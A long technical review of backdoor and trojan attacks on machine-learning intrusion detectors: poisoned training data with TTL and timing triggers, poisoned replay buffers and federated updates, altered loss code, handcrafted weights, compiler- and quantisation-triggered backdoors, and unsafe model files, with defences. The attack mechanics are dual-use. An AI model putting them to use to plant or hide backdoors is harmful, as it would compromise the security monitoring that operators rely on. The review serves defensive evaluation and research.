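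The last column shows the baseline, a label-flipping attack that uses no trigger. The attacker relabels malicious examples as benign until the detector misses every attack of that kind, which takes between 15% and 80% of the labels. Chathoth and Lee correctly conclude that their method needs much less data, but label flipping makes the detector miss these attacks whoever launches them, so any test with ordinary attacks would reveal it. Label flipping also had to reach a success rate of 1, which the trojan never did. A fairer comparison would be with relabelled attacks that carry a trigger, which the work of Bachl and colleagues suggests would be very effective. The baseline shows how much less data an attacker has to poison when using a trigger, but it doesn't show that keeping the labels correct reduces that amount.

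One device was usually enough to plant the trigger. The detector had only seen the trigger in benign traffic from that device, but it also passed attacks containing the trigger from other devices. The effect held across several sizes of neural network and several sets of features, and features based on packet size were the most vulnerable. A firm that records its own training data therefore can't assume that a single compromised camera or sensor is too small a source to matter.

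### Editing the feature table directly

Other experiments edit a finished table of features instead of the packets. In *Feature Importance-Based Backdoor Attack in NSL-KDD* (2023), Jang, An and colleagues changed one feature in attack records and relabelled the records as normal. With 5% of the data poisoned, 87% of attacks carrying the best trigger got past AlertNet, a neural network for intrusion detection, and between 96% and 99.5% got past three simpler models. That trigger used the "flag" feature, which records the status of a connection.

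Setting a different, randomly chosen feature to 0 achieved only 10% on AlertNet. Jang and colleagues attribute the gap to the features' importance. Rarity may matter as well, because adding this trigger barely changed the feature's distribution, which suggests that 0 was already a common value. A detector can't learn much from a mark that thousands of ordinary attacks also carry. The clean detectors were only 76–80% accurate, so some of the marked attacks would probably have passed anyway.

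Spelter and colleagues needed far less poison, though somewhat more than their headline figure of 0.001% suggests. The trojan hid only 28% of password-guessing flows at that rate, 79% at 0.002%, and 100% at 0.005%, or 50 flows in a million. Features based on the gaps between packets needed the least poison, while packet rates needed more unless the researchers poisoned two of them together. The timing result matters because a sender controls its own timing and can change it without altering packet counts or protocol flags, as Ariffin and colleagues observe in their work on poisoned updates.

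### How the designs compare

| Attack | Labels on the poisoned data | Form of the trigger | Success against a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachl and colleagues | Attacker controls them | A small TTL change that any sender can make | 0.998–1.000 |
| Jang and colleagues | Attacker changes them | One edited feature | 0.87 at 5% |
| *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* | Correct | Real or generated connections | About 0.7 with the full trigger |
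| Chathoth and Lee | Correct | Extra packets in a recording | 0.39–0.98 at 2% |

Control over labels seems to make the biggest difference, as expected from the slope calculation. An attacker who controls the labels can train the model to treat almost any rare pattern as benign. For example, TTL variation was almost unrelated to attacks before Bachl and colleagues poisoned the data. Without control over labels, the attacker has to find influential features, accept a lower success rate or poison more data. A buyer who labels traffic in-house therefore prevents the easiest attack, but the harder ones remain possible.

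The poisoning rates can't be ranked precisely because they are measured differently. Spelter and colleagues count flows, and *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* counts 30-second windows. Chathoth and Lee's rate is the share of the training set that comes from the poisoned recording, in which only some packets are triggers. A low rate can also mean a large number of poisoned examples. After *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed duplicates and contradictory labels from the corrected CIC-IDS-2017, 1,715,197 flows remained, including 736 from botnets and 104 from web attacks. Poisoning 0.1% of that dataset would mean marking about 1,700 flows, more than twice the number of botnet flows.

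Jang's trigger may be impractical on a real network, because forcing a connection's status to a chosen value might stop the attack itself from working. Jang and colleagues leave real packets to future work. The two clean-label designs are more realistic but still have gaps. The generated connections in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* could include some that TCP wouldn't allow. Zeek may also record related connections differently if they fall on opposite sides of a window's edge. Bachl's trigger is the most practical, since it only changes a number that the sender sets anyway.

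All four attacks ran on recorded datasets, several of them from test networks. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps in datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, in addition to the known errors in how flows were built and labelled. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) reports that attacks make up 12.65% of the flows in UNSW-NB15, which is far more than most networks would see.

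These flaws could make poisoning look either easier or harder than it is. Clean, repetitive test traffic leaves large parts of the feature space empty, so a model can easily learn a trigger placed there. Real traffic is messier, which should weaken some triggers but also makes poisoned flows harder to spot. The basic finding, that a small share of marked examples can plant a trojan, has held up across datasets, models and research groups, so it probably applies to real networks, though the exact rates probably differ.

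### Checking the data before training

A buyer should ask for the original packet recordings as well as the feature table. Running the same version of the same extractor on the recordings should reproduce the table. If someone has edited single features, as Jang and colleagues did, the two tables won't match. A mismatch shows which flows to inspect, but it doesn't prove tampering, since untampered datasets also contain extraction errors. This check can't find a trigger that is present in the packets themselves.

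A defender can look for suspiciously constant values by listing, for each feature, the values that occur rarely but repeatedly, and counting how many of the flows with each value are labelled benign. Any value that almost guarantees the label "benign" for no technical reason deserves a closer look. In the data that Høyheim and colleagues poisoned, the highest TTL in a flow was normally between 62 and 64, so thousands of flows with 66 stood out in a simple frequency table.

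Smaller amounts of poisoned data are harder to notice. At a rate of 0.005%, UNSW-NB15 would gain about 127 flows with a varying TTL, compared with 7 natural ones. CIC-IDS-2017 would gain about 115 on top of 965, and an analyst who didn't know the original number probably wouldn't notice them. Checking the pattern as well as the count helps, because the highest and lowest TTL in a flow always differ by exactly one in Bachl's trigger, while natural variation is likely to be less uniform.

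Relabelled attacks resemble ordinary attacks in everything but the trigger, so a buyer can also look for them by searching for pairs of flows that have opposite labels but match in all but one or two features. The common cleaning step of looking only for exact duplicates with conflicting labels would miss these pairs. Clean-label poisoning leaves no such pairs, so neither search would find it.

A suspicious value can also be an accident of how the dataset was made, like the TTL differences between attack and benign traffic described earlier. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia et al., 2019) presents a module called TIDED that checks packet recordings for such defects. The cause hardly matters to the buyer at this stage, because a detector that depends on such a pattern is easy to fool either way. The simplest response is to drop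 the feature.

Packets inserted into a recording often break the rules of TCP. Wireshark, a program for inspecting traffic, then warns of acknowledgements for data missing from the recording, reused port numbers, or packets out of order. Packet loss also causes some of these warnings in unaltered recordings, so it helps to compare the number of warnings between devices or between parts of the recording. A device with many more warnings than similar devices is suspicious.

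Chathoth and Lee designed their packets to avoid these warnings, so a recording without any may still be poisoned. But their trigger packets all have the same length, are sent at a fixed interval and go to one address. A search for bursts of equally sized, evenly spaced packets to an address that no other device contacts should find them. Some harmless devices also send regular signals, so an analyst would have to check the results by hand.

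The buyer can record traffic on a network that the supplier can't influence, then look for patterns that are common in the supplier's benign traffic but absent from the recording. Most of these patterns will have innocent causes, such as different software, but the list should be short enough to review if the buyer only considers features that strongly affect the detector's verdict. Comparing whole distributions would help little. In the Neris data, two honest recordings differed from each other by more than the poisoning changed the data, and traffic from two organisations will probably differ even more. The buyer's recording also has to be clean, which is hard to guarantee because their network may already contain a compromised device.

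In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out that checking that a sample is clean requires experts and costs much more for network traffic than for pictures. Their filter does not need a verified clean sample. It assumes that the poison is somewhere in the data labelled benign, groups those examples by their most influential features, and scores the groups step by step to isolate suspicious ones before the final training. In tests on two clean-label attacks from Severi's earlier work, including the attack on network flows described above, the filter cut attack success by up to 90%, even with 5% of the data poisoned, and kept false alarms low. It is less clear whether it would also catch a trigger in a feature that normally has no influence, such as TTL variation.

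## Retraining and shared training after deployment

Detectors become less accurate as networks gain new services, users change their habits and attackers change their tools. Operators therefore retrain them on recent traffic, and each update brings in new flows, new labels and often new versions of the libraries. Every supplier of this data and software gets another chance to plant a trojan, so a buyer who has checked the original training data will have to check again.

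Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, treat installing a retrained model as a security decision, because the new model takes over all later detection. They compared each new model with the current one on labelled traffic before deciding whether to install it. When the new model had enough training data and its own scaling values, this comparison brought no benefit on average. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, installing every new model always did at least as well as never updating. The replays show that updating is usually worthwhile, but they don't show that it's safe, because none of the updates was malicious and a trojaned model would pass the comparison.

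### Poisoning the replay buffer

Retraining only on new traffic causes catastrophic forgetting, where the network learns to detect new attacks but loses its ability to detect old ones. Ariffin and colleagues split CIC-IDS-2017 traffic of eight classes (benign and seven attacks) into four batches and trained a detector on one batch after another. Its final accuracy across all eight classes was 0.0052. A replay buffer, a store of old examples mixed into every update, largely solves this. Keeping 1% of each class raised accuracy to 0.9949, and keeping 10% raised it to 0.9994.

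The buffer persists between updates, so an attacker who changes it once can influence all later training. Ariffin and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the buffer, perhaps through the labelling system that feeds it, but can't change the weights.

Giving every stored flow a wrong label caused the obvious collapse described earlier, to an accuracy of 0.0053, even with a 1% buffer. Larger buffers gave almost the same result. The detector probably still recognises the two attacks in the last batch, which make up 0.52% of the test flows, and mislabels the rest. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that it puts almost everything into a single class, but then macro-F1, the average of the eight classes' F1 scores, couldn't exceed 1/8 (0.125), and they report 0.21.

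Overall accuracy would probably fall much less in a real network, which supplies fresh benign traffic for every update. In this experiment, benign traffic appeared only in the first batch, so all later benign examples came from the corrupted buffer. With fresh benign traffic, an operator might see the damage only in the detection rates for older attacks. *PACOL* (2023) describes a related attack on image classifiers, in which poisoned data makes a model forget one chosen task while its performance on the others may seem unaffected.

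To plant a trojan, Ariffin and colleagues changed the timing features of some stored flows in a fixed way and labelled those flows benign. After each of the three later updates, they estimated how many attacks of one type got through with the trigger. All the types they tried were denial-of-service attacks:

| Buffer size | Final accuracy | Success after update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
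|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9992 | GoldenEye, 150% | slowloris, 100% | GoldenEye, 220% |
| 5% | 0.9982 | Slowhttptest, 100% | GoldenEye, 95.1% | GoldenEye, 199% |
| 10% | 0.9776 | Slowhttptest, 96.4% | GoldenEye, 95.6% | Hulk, 100% |

No success rate can exceed 100%, yet three of these nine do. Ariffin and colleagues didn't count the triggered flows that passed. They estimated the rate from the total number of missed attacks of the chosen type:

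(misses by the poisoned detector − misses by a clean detector) / newly triggered test flows.

Dividing extra misses by triggered flows only works if the new triggers cause all the extra misses. The 150% figure comes from 30 extra misses and 20 triggered flows, so at least ten of the misses came from ordinary differences between two training runs. For the 220% and 199% figures, the test program reused data in which it had already added triggers to GoldenEye flows in an earlier round. The calculation therefore included misses caused by the old triggers but left the flows carrying those triggers out of the denominator.

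The six remaining figures range from 95.1% to 100%, but the one for a 1% buffer is weak evidence. The test program seems to have added the trigger to the same share of test flows as the buffer size, which would be about 11 slowloris flows. Chance differences between training runs produced at least ten misses in the GoldenEye case, so they could account for most of this result too. The other five figures support the narrower conclusion that, with a 5% or 10% buffer, the trojan hid nearly all triggered flows from three types of denial-of-service attack. They come from one dataset and one random seed. The triggers were also added by editing a feature table, and an attacker who slows down a flood to produce the right timing might weaken the attack.

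The trojan may be harder to notice than the accuracy of 0.9776 suggests. With a 10% buffer, about 4,900 triggered flows, or 2.2% of the test set, would have passed as benign. Accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount, so the triggered flows were probably still in the test set when Ariffin and colleagues measured it, and accuracy on clean traffic may hardly have changed. Macro-F1 fell further, from 0.9957 to 0.8933, which they consider the only visible sign of the trojan in the overall figures. But one of their clean detectors, with a 5% buffer, scored only 0.9283. One attack type has only two test flows, so a single error can move macro-F1 by several points.

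Later updates don't reliably remove a trojan. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that ordinary trojans fade as a model's weights adapt to new data. They also designed two that persist, one of which hides in the parts of the network that change least. Even an ordinary trojan could persist if the replay buffer, the stored examples reused in each update, is poisoned, because every update would train the model on the trojan again.

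### Trojans in shared training

Federated learning lets several sites train one detector without sharing their traffic. A server sends the current weights to every site. Each site trains them on its own traffic and returns the result, and the server averages what it receives. If site i has nᵢ training examples and returns weights Wᵢ, the new shared weights are

G = Σᵢ nᵢWᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ.

Every site becomes a supplier whose data nobody else can inspect. Averaging dilutes a malicious site's influence in any one round, but the influence accumulates over rounds. In the earlier example, an attack with a score sum of 5 passes once w, the weight on the attacker's mark, falls below −5. Suppose 2 of 10 equally large sites return w = −10 in every round. The honest sites have no marked flows, so they leave w unchanged. The average is −2 after one round, −3.6 after two and −5.9 after four, at which point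 the marked attack gets through at all ten sites.

An attacker may not need to control a site. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, studied home gateways that learn the normal traffic of internet-connected devices. Compromised devices mixed traffic from the Mirai malware into their normal traffic, and the gateways learned it as normal. With 20 of 100 gateways affected, and malicious traffic equal to 35% of the benign traffic, the shared detector accepted all of the attack traffic while still accepting all of the benign traffic. The trigger is the malware's own traffic, so a test with ordinary Mirai traffic would expose this trojan.

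Robust aggregation means combining updates so that outliers count less. *FLAME* (2021) compares several such rules on traffic from internet-connected devices, against an attacker who controls the malicious sites' whole training process. More recently, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, simulated ten oilfield sites. Two were malicious, and they added a trigger to half of their attack flows and relabelled those flows as normal. The table gives the trojan's success rate in both experiments:

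| Rule | Success in *FLAME* | Success in Aljumaily and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 100% |
| Krum or multi-Krum: keep the updates closest to their neighbours | 100% | 40% |
| Limit the size of updates and add noise | 14.8% | 99% |
| Median or trimmed mean: for each weight, take the middle value, or drop the extremes and average the rest | 0% | 5% |
| FLAME's own method: discard outlying updates, limit the rest and add noise | 0% | Not tested |

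Taking the median or trimmed mean worked best among the simple rules. In the example above, dropping the three highest and three lowest values of w would remove both values of −10. This fails if there are more malicious sites than dropped values. It might also do worse if honest sites are changing the same weights. Aljumaily and colleagues put their trigger in the three least informative features, where malicious changes probably stand out. In the FLAME experiment, the median also reduced accuracy from 100% to 87.7%, while FLAME's own method kept it at 99.8%.

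The 40% for multi-Krum is an average over ten runs. The trojan succeeded completely in five and hardly at all in the other five, so a single run could have made the rule look either perfect or useless. Multi-Krum also accepted only 41% of updates from the sites with the most unusual traffic, compared with 94% from the most typical sites. The unusual sites may be the only ones that have seen certain attacks.

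Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, are more pessimistic. They tested rules that compare each site's update or model with one trained on a small trusted dataset. In the main tests, two of ten sites were malicious, and the trigger added a fixed amount to several rescaled features. When the trigger added 0.5, the trojan's success rate was 40% under plain averaging and 10% under their own rule, RepGuard. When it added 2 or more, the success rate was close to 100% under every rule in that comparison. On another dataset, the rules reduced a strong trigger's success rate from 99.9%, but only to between 40% and 59%.

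An attacker can easily produce a strong trigger. The TTL trigger described earlier reaches the neural network as a value of about 10 if 1% of the flows carry it. Tusar and Sazid state that trimmed mean doesn't stop strong triggers either, but they tabulate success rates only for other rules, so their disagreement with Aljumaily and colleagues remains unresolved.

When RepGuard could test each site's model with the attacker's exact trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, which is a reason to distrust some earlier results. Buyers should ask whether a vendor's defence was evaluated with knowledge of the trigger.

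Another approach is to score each site's model on test data held by the server. *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) removes models with outlying scores, which improved the detection rate for the targeted attack class by up to 70%. The attackers in that study flipped labels or distorted flows but did not plant a trigger. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) shows why scoring works against label flipping. When one of three sites flipped 60% of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell from 0.9996 to 0.8433. The shared detector, a random forest, stayed at 0.9996 because the honest sites' trees outvoted the others. A site that plants a trojan can keep its model accurate on ordinary traffic, so its score would probably look normal.

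Robust aggregation also conflicts with privacy. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of attacks from its updates, with a correlation of 0.81. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but ordinary robust aggregation rules require access to them. The researchers' protocol checks the size and direction of hidden updates, but it never stopped the trojan because the malicious updates looked normal on both measures.

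### What to decide at each update

The operator should decide who may write to the buffer. The job that rebuilds it needs write access, while the training program only needs to read it. Analysts who correct labels can submit changes for someone else to approve. These limits would block the attacker whom Ariffin and colleagues describe, but not an outsider whose poisoned traffic enters the buffer through normal sampling. Capping the number of examples from any one device would limit that outsider's share of the buffer.

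A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the contents change. The rebuilding job should hash the buffer as soon as it finishes, because the simulated attacker struck between the rebuild and the next update. The training program can then check the hash before it starts. A matching hash only proves that the buffer hasn't changed since the rebuild, so this check can't detect poison that was already there. The operator should also freeze and hash a labelled test set that never enters training. Each model version should have its own scaling values, because Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that reusing the old model's values made updates look more harmful than they were.

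For rollback to be useful, each saved version should include the weights, scaling values, buffer and a list of library versions. Restoring old weights but retraining from a poisoned buffer would plant the trojan again. The operator also needs to keep versions from before the infection, which may have happened many updates before anyone noticed. An older detector will miss newer attacks, so the operator may need hand-written rules to catch them. In a federation, the server can rebuild the detector without a suspect site only if it restarts from a version saved before that site's first bad update, and the other sites have to train again.

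Different attacks show up in different measurements:

| Attack | Most likely to reveal it | Unlikely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels in the buffer | Detection rate for each attack type on the frozen test set | Overall accuracy, if most of the test traffic is benign and the detector still recognises it |
| Trojan in the buffer | Differences between stored flows and the original records | Accuracy on clean traffic |
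| Site that flips labels | Accuracy of that site's own model | Accuracy of the shared detector, if honest sites outvote it |
| Site that plants a trojan | Unusual changes to individual weights, though strong evidence is lacking | Accuracy of either model |

To compare the buffer with the original records, the operator needs to keep those records where no one with write access to the buffer can change them. If a timing feature or label differs and the approved corrections don't explain the difference, that is a reason to stop the update.

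## Pretrained models, training code and model files

The trainer, the training code, the finished weights and the conversion tools can each introduce a trojan, even if the buyer has checked every flow in the training data. Researchers have tested most of these routes on images and text, but rarely on network traffic.

### A malicious trainer

Whoever trains a model controls the data, the labels and the loss function. The simplest way to abuse that control is to poison the training data, as Bachl and colleagues did with their TTL trigger. *TrojanFlow* (2022) gives every flow its own trigger. The victim outsources the training or downloads a ready-made classifier and checks its accuracy before using it.

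The attacker trains two neural networks, a classifier and a generator. The classifier takes the sizes of 256 consecutive packets as input. The generator takes the same sizes, plus those of the 256 packets before them, and outputs the number of bytes to add to each packet. It can't shrink a packet, because that would lose data, and it can't exceed the network's maximum packet size. To send a flow with the trigger, the attacker pads the packets with dummy bytes, and an accomplice at the other end removes them.

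Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier first learns from ordinary flows with correct labels and padded flows with the attacker's label. Its weights then stay fixed while the generator learns to minimise

L = L_CE + λ · L₂(m),

where L_CE is small when the padded flows fool the classifier, L₂(m) measures the size of the padding m, and λ sets how much the size matters. Because the networks learn together, the classifier becomes sensitive to exactly the small changes that the generator makes. The final triggers added 0 or 1 byte per packet and increased traffic by 0.02%. With packets of 500 bytes on average, that is one extra byte for every ten packets.

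The experiments used ISCXVPN2016, a dataset for recognising applications such as Skype and Netflix. It concerns traffic classification, not attack detection. The table compares the generated triggers with two fixed ones, a wave and a spike in the packet sizes or payload bytes:

| Classifier | Input | Clean accuracy | Success, generated trigger | Success, fixed wave | Success, fixed spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
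| Convolutional network | Packet sizes | 97.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | Packet sizes | 98.3% | 99.8% | 55.5% | 11.8% |
| Convolutional network | Payload of one packet | 98.8% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

A second task, recognising VPN traffic, has exactly the same six success rates for the two classifiers that read packet sizes. That looks like a copying error, so those figures are best ignored. The figures in the table may also be too high. The researchers cut 10,000 samples of 256 packets from about 200,000 packets, so each packet would appear in about 13 samples unless many samples were mostly filler. If they then split the samples at random, much of the traffic in the test set was also in the training set.

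Five detection methods (Neural Cleanse, GangSweep, TABOR, Artificial Brain Stimulation and Universal Litmus Patterns) all failed to detect the generated triggers. They look for one pattern that changes the verdict on many inputs, and no such pattern exists here. All five detected the fixed spike, and four detected the wave. The trojan with generated triggers was also hard to remove. In the payload classifier, retraining on a tenth of the clean data reduced its success rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 59 and 67 points for the fixed triggers. Retraining on captured trigger flows with correct labels reduced it by 35 points.

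This trojan needs an accomplice at the receiving end to strip the padding, which limits what it could do against an intrusion detector. Someone smuggling data out of a network controls both ends of the connection and can do this, but someone attacking another organisation's web server has no accomplice there, and the padding could break the attack unless the protocol leaves room for it. The generator also needs the packet sizes in advance, which is easy for a file transfer but hard for an interactive session.

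### Compromised training code

A buyer who trains a model in-house avoids the risk of a malicious outside trainer, but still runs other people's code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) shows that an attacker can plant a trojan by altering only the code that computes the loss. The data and the machines were clean, and the attacker never saw the data, the training run or the finished model.

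For each batch, the altered code computes the normal loss. It then copies some of the inputs, adds the trigger, gives the copies the attacker's label and computes a second loss. The training program receives the weighted sum

ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_trojan

and minimises it as usual. The poisoned examples exist only in memory, so inspecting the dataset reveals nothing. The attacker can't choose the two weightings in advance, because the right balance depends on data they haven't seen. The code therefore works them out during training, in a way that stops either task from crowding out the other.

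On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, the classifier was 65.3% accurate with or without the trojan. When the trigger was added, the trojaned classifier labelled 99% of pictures "hen", as the attacker intended. A one-pixel trigger worked equally well in a model whose training had started from existing weights. In a film-review classifier, the trigger was a director's name. The trojan raised the share of reviews with that name rated positive from 53% to 98%, while lowering the model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

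Ordinary software tests would probably miss a malicious change to the code that computes the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch code repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but only someone who knows the normal figures for the same setup would notice. Reading the source code reveals the change, so code review helps more here than against most other attack routes.

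To attack a detector, the altered code would have to match each column to its feature and write values that real packets can produce. For the TTL trigger, it would have to change the mean, maximum and standard deviation together. This seems easy in a project written for one fixed list of traffic features, and much harder in a general-purpose library whose users train all kinds of models.

### Editing the weights directly

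An attacker who has a finished model can plant a trojan without further training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) directly changed the weights of trained image classifiers to build a pathway from the trigger to the output, meant to stay inactive on all other inputs.

Take the earlier attack flow, whose evidence adds up to s = 5 in the last node, and a hidden node that hardly affects the verdict. The attacker changes the hidden node so that it computes

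h = max(0, x − 5),

where x is the scaled value of the trigger feature, and connects it to the last node with a weight of −2. In an ordinary flow x is near 0, so h is 0 and the score stays the same. In an attack with the trigger, x might be 10. Then h is 5, the sum drops from 5 to −5, and the score falls from 0.993 to 0.007.

In a trained network, usually no single node responds only to the trigger. Hong and colleagues therefore switched off nodes one at a time to find those the network could spare. From these they picked nodes that already reacted somewhat differently to the trigger, and increased their incoming weights until their outputs for clean and triggered inputs hardly overlapped. They also adjusted the biases so that clean inputs left these nodes near zero. This protects the trojan from later retraining, because each correction to a weight depends on the output of the node that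 feeds it, and if that output is zero for all clean data, the weight doesn't change.

The trojans succeeded on at least 96% of triggered pictures across four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces), and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample pictures and a few minutes for the smaller networks. Five rounds of retraining lowered the success rate by up to 11%, compared with 16% for trojans planted through poisoned data.

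The results for fully connected networks, in which every node feeds every node of the next layer, matter most for detectors because many flow-based detectors have this design. The method succeeded 100% of the time on the digits and 96–100% on the house numbers, so it doesn't depend on the special layers that image classifiers use.

Hong and colleagues doubt that any tool could reliably find an arbitrary trojan in a given network, and compare the task to finding malicious code hidden in a compiled program. They may well be right about networks with millions of weights. A detector with 10,500 weights is much smaller, but nobody seems to have shown that trojans can be found reliably in a network of that size.

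### Extra branches in the network's structure

Many model files store the network's weights and also its structure, as a graph of operations. An attacker can add a branch to this graph that recognises the trigger and overrides the model's verdict. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these trojans. Unlike trojans in the weights, they can survive retraining from scratch, because the malicious logic is in the graph's operations.

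The survey cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The trojan still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while the success rate of an ordinary trojan from poisoned data fell below 2%. Only 37% of the professional reviewers in a user study noticed the added branch. The survey also cites Qi and colleagues, who inserted a very narrow subnetwork into a finished image classifier without needing any training data. Their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

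The branch can come from the network's designer, a program that searches for designs automatically, or the tool that exports the model to another format. Whether this has happened outside laboratories is unclear. Childress and colleagues say in one place that Protect AI has confirmed such branches in public models, and in another that nobody has publicly shown that the branches can be triggered. The second statement is more reliable because harmless networks also contain branches, which a pattern-matching scanner can flag by mistake.

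Attackers would find it hard to hide extra operations in a detector with three plain hidden layers. Its graph is a short chain of multiplications, additions and cut-offs at zero, so a branch or a comparison would stand out in a list of operations. Hiding them is easier in the larger transformer-based detectors. In either case, the buyer needs to compare the exported file with the intended design, because a trojan added during export doesn't appear in the original source code.

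### Trojans that appear during compilation

ImpNet needed a malicious compiler, but the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used official, unmodified compilers and changed only the model.

Compilers that translate a model for a chip rearrange its calculations to save time. For example, they may turn ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but computers round at each step, so the results can differ in the last digits. For ordinary models, Chen and colleagues measured differences of less than about one in a million, and every sampled input received the same label before and after compilation.

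Their attack magnifies this difference. They set the constants early in the network so that the trigger pushes certain nodes just past their threshold in the compiled version but not in the original. The later layers then turn this small signal into the attacker's label. Across six models and three compilers, the trojan succeeded 100% of the time after compilation and no more often than chance before it. Four detection methods found no trojan in the uncompiled models. The two versions also gave matching results on all clean test inputs, so an operator who compared them on ordinary data would have seen no difference.

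Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular public models and found "natural triggers" in 31, meaning inputs whose label changes when the model is compiled, although nobody planned the change. This is less alarming than it sounds because the search started from inputs for which the model's two best answers were almost tied, so a tiny rounding error can change the label.

### Trojans that appear when weights get fewer bits

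Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32, so that the model runs faster and fits on small devices. With a step size s, each weight W becomes

Q(W) = s · round(W / s).

Quantisation rounds each weight, so if the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.16 becomes 0.2. A malicious trainer can choose the weights so that these small shifts together switch on a trojan. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) describe how the original model then labels triggered inputs correctly and only the quantised one gets them wrong. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication on small images, in which the attack's success rate exceeded 90% at 8 bits.

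A quantisation tool can also plant a trojan. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted trojans in clean models by changing only whether the tool rounded each weight up or down. Their altered tool needed only the small, unlabelled data sample that users normally supply for calibration. At 4 bits, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on most image models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.87 points compared with normal quantisation. It was generally weaker at 8 bits, where the steps are about 16 times smaller and the choice of rounding direction therefore changes each weight less, though one type of image model was still almost fully vulnerable.

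Yang and colleagues propose a repair for malicious weights. Before quantising, the buyer shifts each weight a little in the opposite direction to its rounding error:

W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W).

With α = 0.5, the weight of 0.16 becomes 0.14, which now rounds to 0.1 instead of 0.2. The repair reduced attack success to nearly zero in the image tests, without retraining. However, the procedure favors the α that gives the lowest attack success rate, which a buyer can't measure without knowing the trigger. The researchers acknowledge that the repair also doesn't protect against a tampered tool.

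Tests on the original model miss both kinds of attack. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), researchers have evaluated the great majority of defences only at full precision. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the deployed version needs testing, and the same reasoning applies to a detector. Some operators could avoid the problem by not compressing the detector. If it has 10,500 weights, it takes up only 42 kilobytes at 32 bits, so they have little reason to compress it unless the chip requires whole numbers.

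### Model files that run code when loaded

All the trojans described so far change the model's decisions. A malicious model file can instead run commands as soon as a program opens it. This compromises the host computer, though the model itself may be sound. Most of the incidents on model hubs were of this kind. The distinction is less clear in practice, because code running on the sensor could then replace the model's weights or suppress alerts.

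The best-known unsafe format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which can store instructions that run when the file is loaded. Newer formats describe the model as data, for example in JSON, a plain-text format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes them safe and reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that advertise safer loading. Each flaw allowed a model file to run arbitrary commands.

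In Keras, a model's JSON description could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer of the network, and the loader would call it. After the developers restricted loading to trusted modules, the researchers used Keras's own internal functions to switch off its "safe mode". They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in an older format. In Skops, the safety check examined one part of the description while the loader acted on another. The fixes are in Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0, so a buyer should at least make sure nobody loads models with earlier versions. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary.

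Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably detect malicious model files. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files to the site several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled a harmless Keras model with a custom layer "Unsafe".

Reassuring names seem to influence people. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with a piece of loading code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the share worried about malicious code fell from 83% to 15%.

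More restrictive formats reduce the risk. ONNX, a common exchange format, allows only a limited set of operations, which makes arbitrary commands unlikely. It still stores a graph and weights, so it can carry any of the trojans described above. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that, for language models, safe formats and scanners address code that runs on loading but not behaviour stored in the weights. A digital signature doesn't help either if the signer planted the trojan.

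### What would have to hold for traffic data

The table lists what each attack requires and where researchers have shown it to work. "None found" doesn't rule out unpublished or obscure work.

| Route | Access needed | What changes on disk | Shown on | On intrusion data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious trainer | Control of training | The weights | Traffic classification, images | Yes, with poisoned data. None found with a separate trigger for each flow |
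| Altered training code | The code that computes the loss | A source file, then the weights of each model trained with it | Images, text | None found |
| Edited weights | The finished model and some sample inputs | Some weights, but not the file's structure | Images, game-playing agents | None found |
| Extra branch | The design or the export tool | The graph of operations | Images, language models | None found |
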